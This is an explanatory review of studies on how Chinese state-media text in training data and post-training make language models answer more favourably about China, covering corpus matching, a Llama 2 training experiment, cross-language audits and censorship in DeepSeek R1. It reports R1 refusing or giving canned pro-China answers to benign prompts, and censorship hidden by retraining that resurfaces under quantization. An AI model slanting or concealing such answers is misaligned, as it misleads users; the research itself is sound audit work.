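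In an equivalent experiment on country preferences, researchers would train one copy of the Qwen and Llama base models on a set of Chinese example answers and another copy on an American set. If both models favoured China after the Chinese set but not after the American one, the post-training data would be the cause. If Qwen favoured China more than Llama did after either set, its pre-training would have contributed. Researchers would have to assemble both sets themselves, because the developers disclose too little of their post-training data. The experiment could therefore show how such data can affect a model's preferences, but not how Alibaba's post-training affected Qwen's.

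## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test the effect of training text directly by training copies of a small open model on different texts and comparing the copies' answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 2 in one of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026).

Such an experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished products, which differ in much more than their training text. If copies of one model differ only in the text that researchers added, any gap between them must come from that text or from chance. But a commercial model, trained on far more text and in other ways, may not respond as Llama 2 did. The other five studies therefore look for state media in real training data and for signs of its influence in commercial models.

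### State media in web corpora

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text that overlaps with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

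Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity between their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. If each document contains 100 different sequences, they have to share 20 to reach that threshold. Two research assistants checked a sample. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was higher for documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

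These are shares of documents. The share of text that is state-coordinated is less than 1.64%, because most matching documents contain only some overlapping passages, and many are web pages that combine several items. The researchers also report that matching documents are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state media, the ratio fell to 12.

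Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official sites would therefore miss most of this material.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized phrases from state media. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. These figures include near-copies, and a stricter definition roughly halves them.

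State phrases seem to be harder to guess than ordinary ones. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the openings from state media.

American models have evidently learned from Chinese state media too. But memorized phrases don't show that the text changed what the models write about China. The third study examines whether it did.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

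The researchers chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had seen so little Chinese that it had probably seen almost no state-coordinated media. They continued the pre-training of three copies, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random Chinese documents from CulturaX, without those that resembled state-coordinated media

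The researchers saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then trained all the saved versions and the original Llama 2 on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared a saved version's answer with the original's and picked the more favourable one. A version that hadn't changed would win about 50% of the time.

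After only 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answers in Chinese won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. These are translated examples of how the models answered after 64,000 examples:

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
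| Random Chinese web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The answers on autocracy become more favourable from one row to the next. But the model trained on random web text is more positive about elections than the one trained on unscripted state news, so individual answers don't always follow the average.

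The gap between scripted and other state-controlled news suggests that the scripts themselves matter. The evidence for this is weaker than for the general effect of Chinese text, because the researchers could match the articles only by very broad topics, such as local politics. Scripted articles may simply contain more about the leaders and institutions covered by the questions.

Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the 6,400 examples contained no more than 3.3 million tokens, or about an eight-hundredth of the Chinese text that Llama 2 had already been trained on. This small amount of text probably had a large effect partly because the Chinese articles came at the end of pre-training. As Waight and colleagues point out, text from late in training tends to influence a model more than text from early in training.

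The scripted text was also undiluted, whereas in CulturaX it is mixed with a much larger amount of other Chinese text. None of the three copies was trained on such a mixture, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more favourable a model becomes when 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an ordinary web corpus overlap with state media.

The result held when the researchers trained fewer of the model's parameters, and again when they used the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These checks matter because the published margins of error cover only differences between questions, not chance differences between training runs of the same model. GPT-4o's ratings of individual answers, made without seeing the original model's answer, also became more positive.

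### Effects in other languages and after other post-training

Training on scripted news made answers more favourable to China. The effect was largest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became more favourable, but by less.

In their language test for refusals, Pan and Xu assume that Chinese text mostly affects Chinese answers. The experiment partly supports this, since the Chinese articles affected Chinese answers most. But they also affected English answers, so a model trained on a great deal of Chinese text could favour China in both languages even if post-training did not contribute.

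Post-training also changed the size of the effect. When the researchers translated the post-training instructions and answers into Chinese and repeated the experiment, the three kinds of text made less difference to the model's answers, even though the material was otherwise the same and included no special lessons about China. Commercial developers post-train their models on much more data, often in several languages, so a given amount of state media may well have a smaller effect on a commercial assistant than it had in this experiment. A developer that wanted favourable answers could instead use post-training to strengthen the effect.

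### American models asked in Chinese

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media in the same way, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into a single language. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

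The researchers then used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges for a larger set of questions:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the greater difference, so the effect doesn't seem to disappear as models get larger. The website's newer *Model Audit* found a difference in the same direction in all nine of its models. Correcting the original judges' ratings using a sample of human ratings changed the estimates little.

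Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. This supports the possibility that DeepSeek rates Vladimir Putin relatively highly because Chinese text about Russia is more favourable than English text. A model could learn from Chinese news to be less critical of Russia, even if its developer had no view on Russia.

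The fifth study used real questions. It took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics, and that about half of those ask for a text such as a school essay rather than an opinion.

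Neither study can separate the effect of state media from that of the rest of the Chinese web. People who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly than people who write in English, even when no official tells them what to write. In the experiment with Llama 2, random Chinese text alone made answers more favourable, so some of the language gap in commercial models probably comes from this broader source. Censorship also removes criticism from that text, which makes the government's total influence hard to measure.

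Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language. On questions about China, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable 99% of the time, in both English and Chinese. That is more consistent than the difference between languages within any of the four American models. Chinese text had a weaker effect on Llama 2's answers in English, so Chinese pre-training text alone is a less natural explanation for DeepSeek's English answers than for GPT-4o's Chinese ones. It could still be the explanation, because DeepSeek was trained on far more Chinese text than the experiment used. GPT-4o also judged the answers, including its own, though it would have had to be biased against its own answers for that bias to produce this result.

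### The pattern across 37 countries

Other governments besides China's also control their press. The sixth study covers 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This rule excludes languages such as English and Arabic, in which no single government controls most of the text.

The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the country's own language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which Loaiza and colleagues also used. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable in the local language.

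The researchers plot the estimates for each country and for each of five levels of press freedom, but they don't summarize the relationship in a single number. The least free and most free groups contain only six countries each.

The relationship could have other causes. For example, models may write blander and more positive answers in languages they handle badly, and some of the countries with little press freedom have languages with little text online. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If poor language skills made all answers more positive, the same pattern should have appeared for those two countries. In general it did not, although languages from countries with less press freedom did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China.

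The pattern also held with five alternative measures of media freedom from V-Dem, although it was weaker for the measure of a government's technical ability to censor. It held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, but not for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Differences were much smaller for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially for Claude, which often avoids judging politicians.

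The index measures press freedom, not how much text a government has written. India and Türkiye are both in the least free group, and their governments influence the press differently from China's. A patriotic private press could have the same effect on a model as scripted articles. Waight and colleagues describe the result as correlational and don't consider any of their six studies decisive on its own. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than the alternatives do.

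*Cross-National Audit*, a rerun on nine newer models, reports results in the same direction. It leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, which affects some models much more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result leaves out a large share of the questions.

A smaller study of childhood vaccines suggests that this kind of influence doesn't depend on propaganda. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should get each dose. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own age about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and almost 17% of the time if 98% did. But all three models gave the American schedule most often, even in languages other than English. Text in a national language can shift a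 model's answers towards that country's official position while American sources still dominate, much as the shared-web explanation predicts.

### From favourable answers to country preferences

The experiment with Llama 2 is strong evidence that Chinese text can make a model's answers about China's government more favourable. It is weaker evidence about country preferences, because GPT-4o judged whether the new model described China more favourably than the old one had, not whether the new model preferred China to another country.

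The added text had much smaller effects on answers about the five other countries tested, so China probably rose relative to them, but the experiment doesn't show whether it overtook any of them. For example, if the original model would rate China 2.0 out of 5 and France 4.0, the added text might raise China to 2.6. The new model's answers about China could then be more favorable than the original's nearly every time, yet it would still rate France much higher than China.

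The model's age matters less than its lack of Chinese training text. Llama 3.1 gave similar results, but an American company also trained it mostly on English. A Chinese developer's base model has already been trained on a lot of Chinese text, possibly including much of the same news, so another 6,400 articles might hardly change it. To learn how much state media contributes to a model like Qwen, researchers would ideally remove the state media articles from its corpus and retrain it, which is far more expensive than training Llama on additional articles.

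### Models with training from both countries

Some existing models combine American pre-training with partly Chinese post-training. For example, DeepSeek took Llama models that Meta had pre-trained and trained them further on answers from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. If such a model favoured China more than Meta's own assistant did, Chinese pre-training text could not be the direct cause.

There appears to be no published audit of country preferences in these models. The closest work concerns censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that three related 70-billion-parameter models refuse to discuss. These were Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's R1 version of it, and a further version that the American company Perplexity retrained to remove the censorship.

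The researchers supplied the opening of a list and let the model continue it, as the China Media Project later did with Qwen3. They then tested each listed topic with separate requests, in case the model had invented the list. DeepSeek's version of Llama refused topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, and its refusals differed substantially from the original's. Since the two models share Meta's pre-training, DeepSeek's later training must have introduced the difference.

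Perplexity's version no longer showed this censorship at full precision, but some of the refusals returned when Rager and colleagues compressed the model by storing its parameters as 8-bit numbers. Perplexity's training had apparently hidden part of the earlier behaviour without removing it. A country preference might survive later training in the same way, so a neutral score on one test wouldn't prove that the preference was gone.

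Refusals could also be the less important part of what R1 passes on. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censors but three American models don't treat as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them outright. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer that was positive about China, so an audit of refusals alone would miss most of this behaviour. Because the dataset includes only prompts that R1 censors, these figures don't show how often it behaves this way in general.

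One small comparison hints that distillation doesn't pass on all of R1's bias. In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter version of Llama had a political bias score of about 0.246, close to Claude Opus's 0.238, while R1 had the highest score of the six models. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary Llama, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's training raised the score at all. The score also measures political slant, not how a model ranks countries.

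### A two-by-two comparison

Models of mixed origin could fill part of the design that Itzhak and colleagues used for cognitive biases, in which each base model receives each kind of post-training. The numbers below are invented log-odds in favour of China over other countries:

| | American post-training | Chinese post-training |
|---|---|---|
| American base (Llama) | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Chinese base (Qwen) | −0.5 | +2.5 |

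Each row holds pre-training fixed, and each column holds post-training fixed:

effect of Chinese post-training = ( (0.5 + 1.0) + (2.5 + 0.5) ) / 2 = 2.25

effect of the Chinese base = ( (−0.5 + 1.0) + (2.5 − 0.5) ) / 2 = 1.25

In this example, post-training matters more than the base model, but the two also reinforce each other. Chinese post-training adds 1.5 points to Llama's score and 3.0 to Qwen's. One possible explanation is that Qwen had already learned a favourable view of China, which the post-training then brought out.

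Existing models could fill three of the four cells. DeepSeek trained versions of both Llama and Qwen on R1's answers, and these could fill the Chinese column. Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose American developer published its post-training data, could fill one cell of the American column. Researchers could fill the last cell by training a Qwen base model on Tülu 3's data.

If few of the example answers DeepSeek used to train the Llama and Qwen versions were about politics, those versions might look neutral even though R1 is not, and the comparison would understate what Chinese post-training can do. The comparison would also need to start from base models, because a version of Llama that Meta had already post-trained would reflect both American and Chinese post-training.

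Researchers should run all four models themselves. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with those of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly from theirs, but the answers of a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 sensitive American questions, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable. Researchers who used one model through its developer and another through Amazon could therefore mistake a difference in hosting for a difference in training.

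### Why neutral base models don't contradict the experiment

Bladon and Bent concluded that country preferences originate in post-training, because most of the base models they tested looked neutral and Qwen shifted strongly towards China after post-training. Waight and colleagues changed only the pre-training text, and the resulting assistants wrote more favourably about China. The two results are compatible, partly because the studies tested the models on different tasks.

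Chinese newspapers repeatedly describe the country's political system as a people's democracy, so a model trained on them can repeat that description when asked whether China is an autocracy. It has no news coverage to repeat when the question is about an invented incident in which China and Canada disagree about a pilot's intentions. To favour China there, the model has to apply a general attitude to a new case, and nobody has tested whether training on scripted news produces such an attitude. The near-80% result and Qwen's score of +2.91 therefore can't go on one scale, even though an 80% win rate converts to log-odds of about 1.4. The first also compares two models' answers about China, while the second compares China with other countries.

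The experiment gives another reason to distrust a base model's neutral score. The Llama copies differed only in their pre-training, but the researchers measured the difference after teaching all of them to answer questions. Some of the shift that Bladon and Bent attribute to post-training could likewise come from a preference the base model already had.

Qwen's results by language count against this reading. Scripted news affected Llama most in Chinese, while Qwen favoured China less in Chinese than in English. This difference is easier to explain if Alibaba's post-training, rather than Chinese text, produced most of Qwen's preference in these disputes. Training Qwen's base model on Tülu 3's data, the missing cell of the two-by-two comparison, would test this directly.
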